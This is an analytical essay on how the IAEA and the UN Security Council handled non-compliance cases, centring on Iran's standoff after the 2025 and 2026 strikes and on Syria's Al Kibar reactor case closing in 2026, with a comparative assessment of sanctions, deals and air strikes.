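Iranian officials say that the Board's resolution prepared the ground for the bombing. The Board voted less than a day before the first bombs fell, and the resolution gave Israel's supporters an official document to cite. Alvira (2026) notes in *Compliance Conundrums and the Credibility of the IAEA* that Iran responded to the strikes by attacking Israel militarily and the agency politically, and that it accused Grossi of partiality.

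The attack was not a reaction to the vote, however. Netanyahu said that he had ordered the preparations in November 2024 and had first planned to strike in April. Israeli agents had smuggled drones into Iran and launched them from there on the first night, which must have taken months to arrange. Trump had also given Iran 60 days from the start of talks on 12 April to reach a new deal, and Israel struck on the 61st day. Another round of talks was due on 15 June.

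The Board had its own reasons for acting in June. It had asked for Grossi's assessment seven months earlier, and the European governments needed to decide about snapback before it expired in October. But its members knew that an attack was possible, because the United States had begun moving diplomats out of Baghdad the day before the vote. Nobody has produced evidence that the sponsors timed the finding to help Israel. The finding probably made the attack easier to justify. That is a weaker charge than Iran's, but it is still damaging for an agency that needs governments to admit its inspectors.

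### Snapback and the Cairo arrangement

The IAEA withdrew its inspectors at the end of June for their safety. On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency. Grossi replied that a state cannot suspend its safeguards agreement. Inspectors aim to check highly enriched uranium once a month, and by the end of July they were telling Iran the check was overdue.

On 28 August Britain, France and Germany, which were still parties to the agreement, triggered snapback. The United States had tried to do so in 2020, but almost every other Council member held that it had lost the right when it left the agreement. The three countries offered to extend the deadline by up to six months if Iran readmitted inspectors, accounted for its uranium and resumed talks with the United States.

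On 9 September, Grossi and Abbas Araghchi, Iran's foreign minister, signed an arrangement in Cairo. It set out procedures for inspecting all of Iran's declared plants, and Iran agreed to report on the bombed ones and the material in them. The arrangement gave no date for access to the bombed plants, and the Europeans decided it was not enough. On 19 September, a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted got only four of the Council's 15 votes. A Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month delay failed a week later by the same margin. The six old resolutions, including the order to stop enriching, came back into force on 28 September.

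Snapback had restored the sanctions as designed, but it affected Iran much as the 2006 referral had. The threat of snapback very likely helped produce the Cairo arrangement, but Iran declared the arrangement void once the sanctions returned. Iran still let inspectors into some undamaged sites that autumn. On 20 November the Board voted 19 to 3, with 12 abstentions, to demand full information about the uranium, according to JURIST's *International Atomic Energy Agency demands Iran disclose nuclear status* (2025). Iran formally terminated the Cairo arrangement the same day.

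By late February 2026 Iran had admitted inspectors at least once to every undamaged plant that held nuclear material, as the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026) shows, but to none of the bombed plants. Iran wrote that attacks and continuing threats had made normal safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable". Grossi replied that cooperation could not depend on the removal of perceived threats.

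### The war of 2026

The agency wanted access to Isfahan in particular because satellite pictures showed vehicles regularly coming and going at the entrance to a tunnel complex where Iran had stored uranium enriched to 20% and 60%. On 6 February the IAEA asked to check the complex, and Iran replied that the tunnels had come under "illegal military attacks".

American and Iranian negotiators held indirect talks in Geneva on 17 and 26 February, and Grossi attended to advise on verification. Technical talks were due to start in Vienna the following week. On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked Iran again. The newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat (2026) reported that the first strikes killed Ali Khamenei, the supreme leader.

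The IAEA stopped the inspections it had resumed since the previous summer. Its report of 4 June describes damage to the entrance buildings at Natanz, severe damage to the heavy water plant near Arak, and a damaged structure about 350 metres from the power reactor at Bushehr. The attacking governments said they wanted to prevent an Iranian bomb, but The Algemeiner's *First IAEA Report on Iran’s Nuclear Program Since February Shows Little Change* (2026) observed that three months of war had brought no major change in the agency's assessment of the nuclear programme. Since 2025 that assessment had depended on uranium that inspectors could not see, and the new strikes did not help to locate it.

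In mid-June the United States and Iran signed a 14-point memorandum setting out in principle how to end the war, according to Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026). Grossi announced that inspections would go ahead, but a senior Iranian diplomat contradicted him the same day, saying Iran would discuss the bombed sites only as part of a final agreement, after Washington had acted to end all sanctions (Xinhua, *IAEA head says "initial exchange" held with Iran over nuclear inspections*, 2026). No final agreement followed, and by early September American and Iranian forces were attacking each other again.

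### A referral after fifteen months

The Board had held five meetings without referring its finding to the UN Security Council. At the fifth, on 10 June 2026, it adopted another resolution by 21 votes to 3, with 10 abstentions. The Board recalled its 2025 finding, regretted that Iran had done nothing to correct the non-compliance, and postponed the referral.

The Board finally referred Iran to the Security Council on 9 September 2026. The vote was 23 to 3, with Russia, China and Niger against and eight members abstaining. Another member could not vote because it owed the agency money, according to ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026). The Board closed its long-running case on Syria the same week.

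The four sponsors said in a statement published by the UK government, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), that the Statute obliged the Board to report non-compliance, that the Board had delayed to give Iran time, and that the delay had achieved nothing. Iran had not admitted inspectors to any nuclear plant in the three months before the vote. Russia, China and Iran replied jointly that the referral had no legal basis and risked politicising a technical matter (Davenport and Rostampour, *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council*, 2026).

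After waiting 15 months, the sponsors could hardly present the step as automatic. They had held it back as a threat, but the threat had weakened. In 2006 Iran had faced the possibility of its first UN sanctions. By 2026 snapback had already restored all six resolutions, and any further measures would need the consent of Russia and China.

China and Russia have also found a way to weaken the sanctions that did return. Council sanctions committees decide which companies and people to list, consider exemptions and follow up reports of violations, and they work by consensus. On 10 September the two governments again refused to recognise the committee for Iran as legitimate, which effectively stopped its work (Kossaify (2026), in *UN sanctions committee paralyzed as nuclear watchdog refers Iran to Security Council*). Snapback prevented a veto on restoring the sanctions, but it did not prevent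 members from blocking the committee that would run them. The American envoy said that Washington would consult its partners about other ways to strengthen enforcement. The EU had already restored its own oil and banking measures in September 2025, but China, Iran's main customer, does not recognise the UN sanctions.

The Council discussed the referral on 27 October, and Grossi again asked Iran for access. Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) described the referral as largely symbolic because vetoes were likely. Iran let inspectors into Bushehr from 12 to 15 September, within days of the Board's vote. This is weak evidence that the referral worked, because the agency normally inspects the reactor every quarter and had been there in June.

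### The position in November 2026

In a confidential report of 13 November, the IAEA wrote that it "is not able to conclude that there has been no diversion" of Iran's declared material (The Times of Israel, *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*). The agency also expressed growing concern about the fourth enrichment plant. Seventeen months after Iran declared the plant, the agency did not know exactly where it was or whether it held any uranium. Diplomats believe it is inside the Isfahan tunnels, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

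The largest worry is the 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60%. IAEA inspectors had measured 432.9 kg of it before the June 2025 attack, and the agency estimated the rest from the plants' operating records. The IAEA and Western governments believe most of the uranium survived (Dawn's *UN nuclear watchdog report says Iran must allow inspections*). Grossi spoke in June 2026 of a "widespread impression" that it was still near where Iran had kept it before the bombing, but no one has been able to confirm this.

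Iran's terms for access have shifted over the year, and most of them are outside the IAEA's control:

- In its recent letters to the agency, Iran said that talks on inspections could not resume while Trump kept threatening to attack its nuclear plants.
- On 15 November Kazem Gharibabadi, the deputy foreign minister, said that the war must end permanently and that Iran's other conditions must be met.
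- On 29 November, after the Board's latest meeting, Mohammad Eslami, the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, said that the IAEA must first condemn the strikes, as Republic World's *Iran Sets Condition For IAEA Nuclear Inspections* (2026) reported.

Iran's ambassador told the Board that blaming his country for the loss of monitoring reversed cause and effect (Press TV, *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats*, 2026). His argument is valid for the summer of 2025, when no inspector could have worked safely at Natanz. It is much weaker for the 17 months of silence about the uranium, because Iran could have sent the IAEA a written account without opening any site. The United States, Britain, France and Germany told the same meeting that there was no technical obstacle to access and that inspectors had long been ready to return (Murphy, *West presses Iran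 at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*, 2026).

### Wrecked plants and missing uranium

The strikes destroyed or badly damaged all three Iranian enrichment plants known to be operating, and Iranian officials say that enrichment has stopped. Grossi said in October 2026 that he had seen no sign of attempts to repair or rebuild the bombed sites. In the four weeks before the strikes, Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60% had grown by about 32 kg. At that rate, Iran would have made roughly 600 kg more by November 2026, enough for another 14 bombs. A negotiated limit might also have prevented this, but none was in force.

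The bombing did much less about the enriched uranium that Iran already had. Enriching uranium from 60% to 90% for one bomb takes only about 60 to 90 separative work units, depending on how much uranium-235 is left in the waste, compared with 5,400 when starting from natural uranium. A cascade of about 170 advanced centrifuges, each supplying perhaps five units a year, could do the 60% to 90% step in around a month. Iran had some 20,000 centrifuges before the war, so it would need to have saved or secretly built the equivalent of less than 1% of them.

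The IAEA cannot say whether it did. The agency began losing track of the centrifuges in February 2021, long before the bombing, when Iran shut inspectors out of the workshops that made the parts. Within months, Grossi was warning the Board that the record was deteriorating, in remarks quoted by the research organisation Crisis Group. Iran is responsible for that loss. The agency still had a good record of the uranium on 12 June 2025, but that record ended with the attack and Iran's refusal to report afterwards.

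Intelligence makes up for some of this. Israel had penetrated the programme deeply, satellites watch the tunnel entrances, and any attempt to move or enrich the uranium could bring another attack. Iran would also have to turn the uranium into a weapon after losing many of the people who knew how. But *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites*, by Albright, Burkhard and Faragasso, lists a mountain complex near Natanz among the important sites that were not attacked in June 2025, and intelligence agencies have before now both missed hidden programmes and reported ones that did not exist.

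On balance, the strikes made a large Iranian arsenal less likely for some years but made it harder to rule out a small one. Before the attack, governments knew that Iran was weeks from having material for a bomb, and inspectors would probably have noticed if it had started the final step toward producing that material. Governments would now have to detect that step without inspectors.

The gap will become harder to close the longer it lasts. Inspectors who got into the tunnels would have to find, weigh and sample every cylinder. If some of the uranium were missing, they would have to work out, without seals or camera footage, whether a bomb had burst its container or someone had driven it away.

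## Syria, 2007–2026: fifteen years without a Council response

The IAEA Board closed its case against Syria on 9 September 2026, the same day it reported Iran to the Security Council. It had reported Syria to the Council in June 2011 for secretly building a nuclear reactor, which Israel had bombed in 2007. The Council took no action, and Syria kept inspectors away from the disputed sites until 2024. President Bashar al-Assad was overthrown that December. In the summer of 2026, the new government showed the IAEA about 73 tonnes of uranium metal, most of it fuel made for the destroyed reactor.

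### The reactor and the Israeli strike

The reactor stood near the Euphrates in the eastern province of Deir ez-Zor, at a site news reports often call Al Kibar. It closely resembled North Korea's small reactor at Yongbyon, which can make roughly one bomb's worth of plutonium a year. Reactors of this type run on natural uranium, so Syria did not need an enrichment plant. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Syrian Arab Republic* (2011) records allegations that the reactor was built with North Korean help and had no equipment for generating electricity.

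Israeli aircraft destroyed the building on 6 September 2007, before Syria had loaded any fuel. Syria protested only quietly about the violation of its airspace, according to NTI, an American research group. Israel did not publicly admit to the strike until 2018.

George W. Bush wrote in his memoirs that Ehud Olmert, Israel's prime minister, had asked him to bomb the reactor. Bush preferred to expose it and involve the IAEA, but Olmert would not wait. The United States briefed the agency only in April 2008, seven months after the strike. Syria had already salvaged equipment from the ruins, demolished and buried the rest, and levelled the site by the end of October 2007.

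The strike ended the reactor project, and nobody has found evidence that Syria tried to build another. Iraq had responded to the bombing of Osirak by starting a large secret enrichment programme, but Syria had relied on foreign help and was in a civil war within five years. The strike also destroyed much of the evidence. If the IAEA had received the intelligence in early 2007, it could have asked to see an intact building. But Syria might then have stalled until the reactor was running, and bombing it at that point would have risked spreading radioactive material.

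### One visit to the site

Inspectors visited Deir ez-Zor once, in June 2008. Their samples contained particles of chemically processed natural uranium, as well as graphite and stainless steel. Syria said the building had been a missile-related military site and the uranium came from Israeli munitions. It refused to let the inspectors return, see the debris or visit three other sites that might have supported the project. Like North Korea in 1993, it argued that military sites were exempt from inspection, and the IAEA again rejected the argument.

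Syria cooperated more on a smaller matter, the unexplained uranium particles that inspectors had found in 2008 and 2009 at a declared research reactor near Damascus. After two explanations failed, Syria admitted to unreported experiments with tens of grams of a uranium compound. In April 2011 it let inspectors take samples at a plant in Homs where it said the uranium had originated, and the IAEA moved the issue to routine inspections. This admission did Syria little harm, whereas admitting to a plutonium reactor would have proved that it had lied for years.

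### The special inspection that nobody requested

The IAEA could have requested a special inspection of the disputed sites. Amano, who became Director General in December 2009, repeatedly told the Board that Syria was not cooperating enough for the agency to do its work. According to *The IAEA and Syria* (Hibbs 2011), the United States urged him to request the inspection, but he did not. Crail interviewed former officials about this for *IAEA Sends Syria Nuclear Case to UN* but reports no official reason for the omission.

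Amano probably doubted he had enough support, because the Board was divided over Syria. A similar request in 1993 had prompted North Korea to announce that it was leaving the NPT. Inspectors also had little left to see at Deir ez-Zor.

But the three related sites were a good reason to request a special inspection. Olli Heinonen, who led the Syrian investigation until August 2010, called one "a logical step". Bruno Pellaud, a former head of safeguards, said a Syrian refusal would have strengthened the referral. They were probably right, because a refusal could have counted as a breach whatever the ruined building had been. An inspection might also have found nuclear evidence, since samples the IAEA finally took at the three sites in 2024 revealed processed uranium at one of them.

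### How the IAEA reached "very likely"

Without new access, the agency compared Syria's account with satellite pictures, purchase records and what inspectors had seen in 2008. Images from two member states, taken just after the bombing, showed the remains of a central hall, a cylindrical radiation shield and a pond for used fuel. The IAEA bought its own radar image, which was consistent with those images. The agency also concluded that Syria had added walls and a roof to disguise the building's shape.

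| Syria's explanation | What the IAEA found |
|---|---|
| The river pumps supplied a civilian water plant 5 km away | Before the strike the pumps were connected to the destroyed building and not to the water plant. Syria laid the connection to the plant afterwards |
| The area had too little electricity for a reactor | The site had buried high-voltage equipment, and all the river pumps were working in June 2008 |
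| The uranium came from Israeli munitions | The shape and distribution of the particles made this improbable |
| The building had a missile-related purpose | Its layout and openings did not suit missiles, which would not have needed so much cooling water |
| Syria bought barite, a mineral that helps concrete block radiation, for hospital treatment rooms | The shipping papers gave its use as acid filtration, and Syria stopped the deliveries after the strike |

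None of these points proves that the building was a reactor, and the graphite particles were too small for the agency to test their purity. The pump evidence is the hardest to explain away, because inspectors had seen the equipment themselves and commercial satellite images showed how Syria had changed it.

On 24 May 2011 Amano reported that the building was "very likely" a reactor that Syria should have declared. Hibbs writes that the agency's technical experts were virtually certain and that cautious lawyers added the qualification. The judgement easily met the balance of probabilities, the standard that Carlson recommends. But Crail reports that several governments objected because it was not definitive and the agency had relied on other countries' intelligence. They had some reason to be wary after the false American claims about Iraq.

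### The finding and the Council's inaction

Two days after Amano's report, Syria wrote that it was "ready to fully cooperate". At a technical briefing on 2 June, Syria disputed the agency's conclusion but offered no evidence of its own. On 9 June the Board found Syria in non-compliance for building the reactor without declaring it or supplying its design. In the same resolution, the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT safeguards agreement in the Syrian Arab Republic* (2011), the Board decided to report Syria to the Security Council. With Iran, it had delayed that decision after finding non-compliance.

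Seventeen members voted in favour. Russia, China, Azerbaijan, Ecuador, Pakistan and Venezuela voted against, 11 members abstained, and Mongolia was absent. Brazil, India and South Africa, which then held seats on the Security Council, were among those that abstained. Together with Russia and China, this meant that five of the Council's 15 members had declined to support the resolution before the case reached them.

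Neville Whiting, the IAEA official responsible for safeguards in Syria and Iran, briefed the Council behind closed doors on 14 July. Britain's ambassador called it a "devastating briefing" that allowed only one conclusion, RFE/RL reported. Russia and China replied that a destroyed site threatened nobody. The Chinese envoy, Wang Min, said, "We should not talk about something that does not exist," Israel National News reported. The Council took no immediate action, according to Reuters' *IAEA brings allegations of Syrian nuclear work to UNSC*. It never adopted a resolution or statement on the case.

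The Russian and Chinese argument was a reasonable objection to heavy sanctions, since Syria had no reactor left to shut down, but it was a poor reason to do nothing about access. A reactor close to completion needs tens of tonnes of fuel, and nobody had accounted for any. The Council could have ordered Syria to open the related sites without penalizing it. Heinonen had suggested that the Council give the IAEA wider powers.

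Politics probably mattered at least as much as the legal argument. Assad's forces were attacking protesters, and the day before the Board's vote, European governments circulated a draft Council resolution condemning him. Hibbs attributes Russia's vote to its good relations with Assad and its anger over NATO's campaign in Libya. In October 2011, Russia and China vetoed a resolution on the crackdown.

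Inspectors gained no access to the disputed sites for thirteen years after the finding. Syria had sent a letter under the threat of a referral, but it had little reason to do more once the Council had shown that it would not act. The civil war would have kept inspectors away for part of this time anyway, and Islamic State held the area around the reactor for several years.

### Access before and after Assad's fall

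The first opening came in 2024, while Assad was still in power. After a renewed push by Grossi, the Syrian government let the IAEA take samples at the three related sites. The agency reported the results the following year. *IAEA Confirms Uranium Samples From Syria* (Shetty, 2025) notes that particles from one site were consistent with turning uranium ore concentrate into uranium oxide. Assad still did not declare the reactor or its fuel, and it is unclear why he agreed to the sampling after so long.

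Rebels overthrew Bashar al-Assad in December 2024. In June 2025 the new president, Ahmad al-Sharaa, promised IAEA Director General Rafael Grossi unrestricted access. Progress was slow at first, and a year later the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(e)* (2026) still expressed hope for an inspection with sampling at Deir ez-Zor. On 17 July 2026, Syria wrote to the IAEA about a storage site it had never declared.

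Grossi visited the site on 18 August with senior inspectors. The agency confirmed about 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal there, including 55 tonnes in finished fuel rods, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA reports progress in Syria investigation, none in Iran*. The Yongbyon reactor holds about 50 tonnes of fuel, so Syria had roughly enough rods to load a reactor of that size once. Syria had made the fuel at another undeclared plant.

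Workers dug up the cooling system at Deir ez-Zor. Inspectors checked the excavation on 29 August and confirmed that the system was consistent with a reactor, as The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.N. report finds Syria was building a nuclear reactor in Deir el-Zour* (2026) reported. The agency could now also explain the three related sites. One had processed uranium or made fuel, and the other two had stored construction material. Syria had planned to reprocess used fuel at one of those two.

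Grossi told reporters that the reactor was "almost completed" when Israel bombed it and that its design was very efficient at making weapons material. Murphy (2026) reports in *Syrian nuclear reactor could have been useful for weapons, IAEA chief says* that he also said the old government's intentions "cannot be judged". An inspector is right to be cautious, but a hidden reactor with no apparent means of generating electricity, together with plans for reprocessing, is strong evidence of a weapons option.

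The discovery also showed that the argument Russia and China made in 2011 was weak. Tonnes of reactor fuel had remained in Syria without safeguards through more than a decade of civil war. The fuel was natural uranium, which cannot explode in a nuclear bomb and is too weakly radioactive to be of much use in a dirty bomb. But a government with a similar reactor could have used it to make plutonium.

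### Why the new government disclosed the fuel

The change of government is the main explanation. Syria's new leaders, like Romania's in 1992, could blame the violation on a ruler they had replaced. They also wanted trade and recognition. The Syrian atomic energy commission said closing the case would remove a basis for sanctions and make it easier to get research grants and training abroad (Jairoudieh, 2026, *IAEA board removes Syria nuclear non-compliance item from agenda*).

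The disclosure was less spontaneous than Syria's letter suggests. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Israel and the United States had spent more than a year discussing nuclear material at a location they called Site 99. Israel had bombed the entrances soon after Assad fell, and Israeli officials said they had threatened to bomb again if the material stayed. Syrian officials told the Americans they had not known about it. When Israel detected movement nearby in 2026, the Trump administration asked Israel to hold back and brought in the IAEA. The agency has not said whether Site 99 is the site in Syria's letter, but the two accounts match closely.

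These claims come from unnamed officials, and an American official denied that Israel had been about to bomb. Pressure from Israel and the United States probably still affected when Syria disclosed the fuel. It explains much less about why Syria was willing to disclose it, because Israel bombed targets in Syria hundreds of times during the civil war and Assad never revealed the fuel.

### Closing the case

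Syria gave the IAEA the missing accounts of its uranium and the designs of its undeclared plants, and the agency put the material under seals and cameras. On 9 September 2026 the Board declared by consensus that Syria was no longer in non-compliance. Egypt, Jordan, Morocco and Saudi Arabia had proposed the resolution, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA board resolves issues over past Syrian nuclear activities*. Asharq Al-Awsat's *UN Nuclear Watchdog Board Wraps up Probe into Syria’s Past* reported that the draft encouraged Syria to continue the excavation and asked Grossi to keep reporting on it.

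The Board had good grounds to close the case, because Syria had admitted the violation and handed over what the agency asked for. But it acted eight days after receiving Grossi's report, while important questions were still open. Grossi said nobody had asked him to investigate North Korea's alleged role further (Al-Monitor, 2026). Britain supported the closure but wanted to know where the uranium had come from, its representative said in *Syria* (Farrey, 2026). The answers could reveal whether the same suppliers had helped other countries.

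The fate of the fuel is also unsettled. American officials told Axios in August that they hoped it would be removed by the end of the year, but Syria says it will stay in the country under IAEA supervision. Britain also urged Syria to bring an Additional Protocol into force. Until Syria does, inspectors will depend largely on the new government's goodwill to look for anything else that Assad left behind.

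## Which responses changed behaviour

The table lists the eight states in the order that evidence against them emerged. Iran appears twice because the Board made separate findings against it in 2005 and 2025. The fourth column covers only sanctions that the Security Council ordered.

| State | First evidence | Board's finding | First binding UN penalty | What changed, and for how long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
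| Iraq | June 1991 | July 1991 | August 1990, over Kuwait | Inspectors dismantled the programme and had removed the bomb-usable fuel by February 1994. Iraq never restarted it |
| Romania | April 1992 | June 1992 | None | The secret work had ended in 1985 |
| North Korea | Mid-1992 | April 1993 | October 2006, after a narrower ban on missile trade in July | The reactor stood idle from 1994 to 2003 and from 2007 to 2013. The last inspectors left in 2009 |
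| South Korea | November 1997 | None | None | The experiments had ended by 2000, and inspectors settled the open questions by 2007 |
| Iran (secret enrichment) | August 2002 | September 2005 | December 2006 | Iran fed no gas into centrifuges for 27 months from November 2003. It kept to the main limits of the nuclear agreement from January 2016 to July 2019 |
| Libya | December 2003 | March 2004 | None | Libya surrendered its enrichment equipment within three months and never rebuilt it |
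| Egypt | September 2004 | None | None | The experiments had ended in 2003, and Egypt corrected its records |
| Syria | April 2008 | June 2011 | None | An Israeli strike had ended the reactor project in 2007. A new government showed inspectors the fuel in 2026 |
| Iran (undeclared uranium) | Early 2019 | June 2025 | September 2025 | Air strikes halted known enrichment in June 2025. Inspectors had not returned to the bombed plants by late November 2026 |

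Libya gave up the most and never faced a UN penalty for its nuclear work, while North Korea has built dozens of warheads and has been under UN sanctions for twenty years. The Security Council mostly imposed penalties on governments that had already refused to give way, so this contrast does not show that penalties backfire. Looking at what each government did as the pressure on it changed is more useful.

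### Findings and Council demands

The Board's non-compliance findings did not by themselves open a disputed site or remove any uranium in any of the six states concerned. Goldschmidt (2006) writes in *The Urgent Need to Strengthen the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Regime* that the Board declared North Korea in non-compliance every year for ten years, and that other governments added no penalties in response.

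Governments conceded more when they were trying to avoid a vote. Iran admitted its centrifuge tests ten days before a Board deadline in 2003, and Syria promised full cooperation two weeks before the finding of 2011. Syria did not keep its promise after the Board voted and the Security Council failed to act. The threat of a finding can therefore win concessions, but the vote ends that pressure unless the state expects worse consequences to follow.

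A finding of non-compliance has few drawbacks for the Board, but the accused state can respond by withdrawing cooperation it gave voluntarily, as Iran did in 2006 when it stopped applying the Additional Protocol. The main benefit of a finding is that it influences other governments. Russia and China probably would not have voted for sanctions on Iran without one.

Binding demands from the Security Council did no better by themselves. Iran had 164 centrifuges enriching uranium when the Council ordered it to stop in Resolution 1696, and about 3,900 four years later. Iraq did let inspectors into hundreds of sites after the Council adopted Resolution 1441, but it had agreed to readmit them two months before the resolution, when it feared an invasion.

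### Sanctions

UN sanctions did more to limit what governments could buy than to make them disclose their activities. They kept a machine for making centrifuge rotors out of Iraq, but four years of embargo did not get Iraq to disclose its crash programme. After a near-total ban on its main exports in 2017, North Korea paused testing and offered to trade away Yongbyon, but it did not readmit inspectors or stop enrichment. Much of the harm from sanctions fell on ordinary people, above all in Iraq, which the embargo impoverished for over a decade.

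American and European sanctions did more damage to Iran's economy than the Security Council's, and Russia and China could not veto them. The American sanctions also offer the closest thing to a controlled comparison among these cases, because the United States imposed similar financial sanctions on Iran twice.

Before 2015 the United States came to accept limited enrichment in Iran and offered sanctions relief, and Iran then shipped out nearly all its enriched uranium. After 2018 the United States demanded an end to enrichment. Iran's oil exports fell to less than half their 2013 level, but Iran expanded its nuclear programme.

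The comparison is imperfect because by 2018 Iran had seen one American president abandon his predecessor's agreement and had less reason to trust another. But the greater economic damage did not make up for the lack of an offer Iran would accept.

### Negotiated exchanges

Exchanges are the only response that got inspectors in, stopped forbidden work and removed nuclear material without a war or a new government. Libya's exchange lasted. The limits on Iran held for three and a half years. The first North Korean deal stopped the reactor for about eight years, and the second for about six.

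When a deal collapsed, a country could advance its nuclear programme much faster if its nuclear material had never left. North Korea kept its used fuel rods in 1994, and the storage pond was empty about a year after the inspectors left. Iran had sent its stockpile to Russia, so it had to accumulate uranium again. It first enriched to 60% in April 2021, nearly three years after the United States left the agreement. Iran delayed partly by choice, breaking the limits in stages to win concessions, but it could not have moved as fast as North Korea did.

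The incentives were modest compared with the cost of a war. North Korea got fuel oil and an unfinished reactor site, and Iran mostly got access to its own money and to markets. The deals also had drawbacks that are harder to measure. They rewarded governments for stopping work that they should have declared or never begun. To get the 1994 and 2015 deals, the United States and its partners also accepted less scrutiny of past violations, which made it harder to determine later what each country still had.

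### Air strikes

*Attacking the Atom* (Kreps and Fuhrmann, 2011) examined 16 attacks on nuclear facilities between 1942 and 2007. It found that peacetime attacks delayed the target's programme only modestly. Wartime attacks delayed programmes less, because they missed or because the attackers did not know where the important plants were.

The evidence on peacetime attacks is thin. Fuhrmann and Kreps (2012), in *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities*, count only two since 1941, Israel's raids on the Iraqi and Syrian reactors. Each country had concentrated its effort on a single reactor that was not yet running. The raid on Iraq deterred France, a supplier, from helping the programme again. But by Iraq's own account, the raid also led it to commit to secret enrichment.

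According to these results, bombing delays a programme most when the threat is still distant, but that is also when an attack is hardest to justify under international law.

Fuhrmann and Kreps doubted in 2012 that bombing would work against Iran, because its plants were scattered, some might be hidden, and its engineers could rebuild fairly quickly without foreign help. The two were partly wrong, because the 2025 strikes wrecked the known enrichment plants, and sixteen months later Grossi had seen no attempt to rebuild them.

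Their warning about hidden sites has held up better, because inspectors still cannot locate Iran's fourth enrichment plant. The IAEA believes more than 200 kg of Iran's uranium enriched to 60% remains at one site, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*, but it has not been able to check.

Strikes have a poor record of restoring inspections. In January 1993 the United States hit the Zaafaraniyah plant near Baghdad with cruise missiles because Iraq was obstructing inspectors. Fuhrmann, in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, credits the attack with significantly curtailing electromagnetic enrichment. That seems to overstate its effect, since inspectors had already done most of their demolition work by November 1992. By his account, the December 1998 bombing hit only one site relevant to the nuclear programme. Iraq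 kept weapons inspectors out for nearly four years afterwards.

The strikes on Iran in June 2025 also caused inspectors to lose track of the country's enriched uranium, and the war killed more than 1,000 people.

### Occupation and new governments

Occupying Iraq gave investigators the most complete access of any response, but they only confirmed that there was no nuclear programme to stop. The invasion and the violence that followed killed well over 100,000 Iraqi civilians.

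New governments in Romania and Syria avoided the cheater's dilemma because they could disclose their predecessors' violations. But Romanians and Syrians overthrew their rulers for reasons unrelated to these violations, and no foreign government can count on an overthrow. In Syria, the disclosure came 15 years after the finding, following a long civil war.

Killing Iran's supreme leader in the opening strikes of 2026 was not enough to change the country's behaviour either. The government stayed in power and still would not admit inspectors to the bombed plants.

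### How much did speed matter?

The Board made its finding within weeks on Iraq, in under three months on Libya and in about nine months on North Korea. It took just over three years on both Iran's secret enrichment and Syria, and more than six years on Iran's undeclared uranium. It could move quickly once a state had admitted the main facts or flatly refused access, but was slower when governments were negotiating or the state answered just enough questions to keep the inquiry going.

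The wait between a finding and UN sanctions varied even more. It lasted thirteen and a half years for North Korea, 15 months for Iran after the 2005 finding, and about three and a half months for Iran in 2025 because of snapback.

Even so, inspectors did not regain access to the bombed plants. *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant IAEA access* (News, 2026) reported that in late October 2026 the only plant in Iran open to inspectors was the power reactor at Bushehr. Iran was cooperating there on equipment to check used fuel before it went into a new dry store, so it seems willing to admit inspectors where it has a practical reason.

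Restoring the sanctions also did not ensure that anyone would monitor them. On 17 September 2026 Russia and China vetoed an American draft to extend UN monitoring of the sanctions on Iran (Massoud, *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring*, 2026). Eleven members voted for it and two abstained. The General Assembly discussed the veto on 1 October (Global Issues, *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran*, 2026), but it cannot overturn one.

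Nobody can tell from this case what quick sanctions would have achieved on their own, because the bombing came between the finding and snapback. Iran blames the attacks for its refusal, and the IAEA accepted in its report of 13 November that they had created an "unprecedented situation". The agency proposed "technical and gradual measures" to bring inspectors back, according to Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*.

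Delay does the most harm when the state can keep working on its nuclear programme in the meantime. Between 2003 and 2006, North Korea separated the plutonium from its used fuel and tested a bomb while the Security Council did very little. Iran's centrifuges were mostly idle during the long wait for its first non-compliance finding, because it had agreed to suspend enrichment. Getting a state to freeze its programme early may therefore matter more than penalising it early.

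### The programmes that never started

Eight states are too few for reliable statistics, and most of those with serious programmes faced several kinds of pressure at once. Harsh responses were used mainly in the hardest cases, which makes them look less effective than they might be elsewhere. A list of violators also leaves out any government that considered building a bomb but was deterred by the likely punishment.

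The political scientist Nicholas Miller tried to account for these missing cases in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014). He analysed countries worldwide from 1950 to 2000, together with a new data set of American non-proliferation sanctions, and studied the South Korean and Taiwanese weapons programmes in detail.

Miller found that since the late 1970s, when American laws made the threat of sanctions credible, they had failed to halt programmes already under way. But they had deterred other governments from starting, and so helped to reduce the rate at which countries sought nuclear weapons. His explanation is a selection effect:

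1. Leaders consider the risk of sanctions before they start a weapons programme.
2. Those whose countries depend heavily on the United States for trade or protection have the most to lose, so they hold back.
3. The governments that go ahead are mostly isolated ones that sanctions can hurt less.
4. The United States then imposes sanctions on those governments, and the sanctions usually fail.

This fits the cases well. Iraq, North Korea, Libya, Iran and Syria did not rely on American protection, while South Korea did and gave up its weapons programme in the 1970s under American pressure. Reviewers of Miller's later book also found his evidence on American sanctions convincing, in a roundtable published by the online security studies forum ISSF.

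Countries under American protection have less need for nuclear weapons, so their restraint may come as much from feeling safe as from fear of punishment. The two motives are hard to separate in national statistics.

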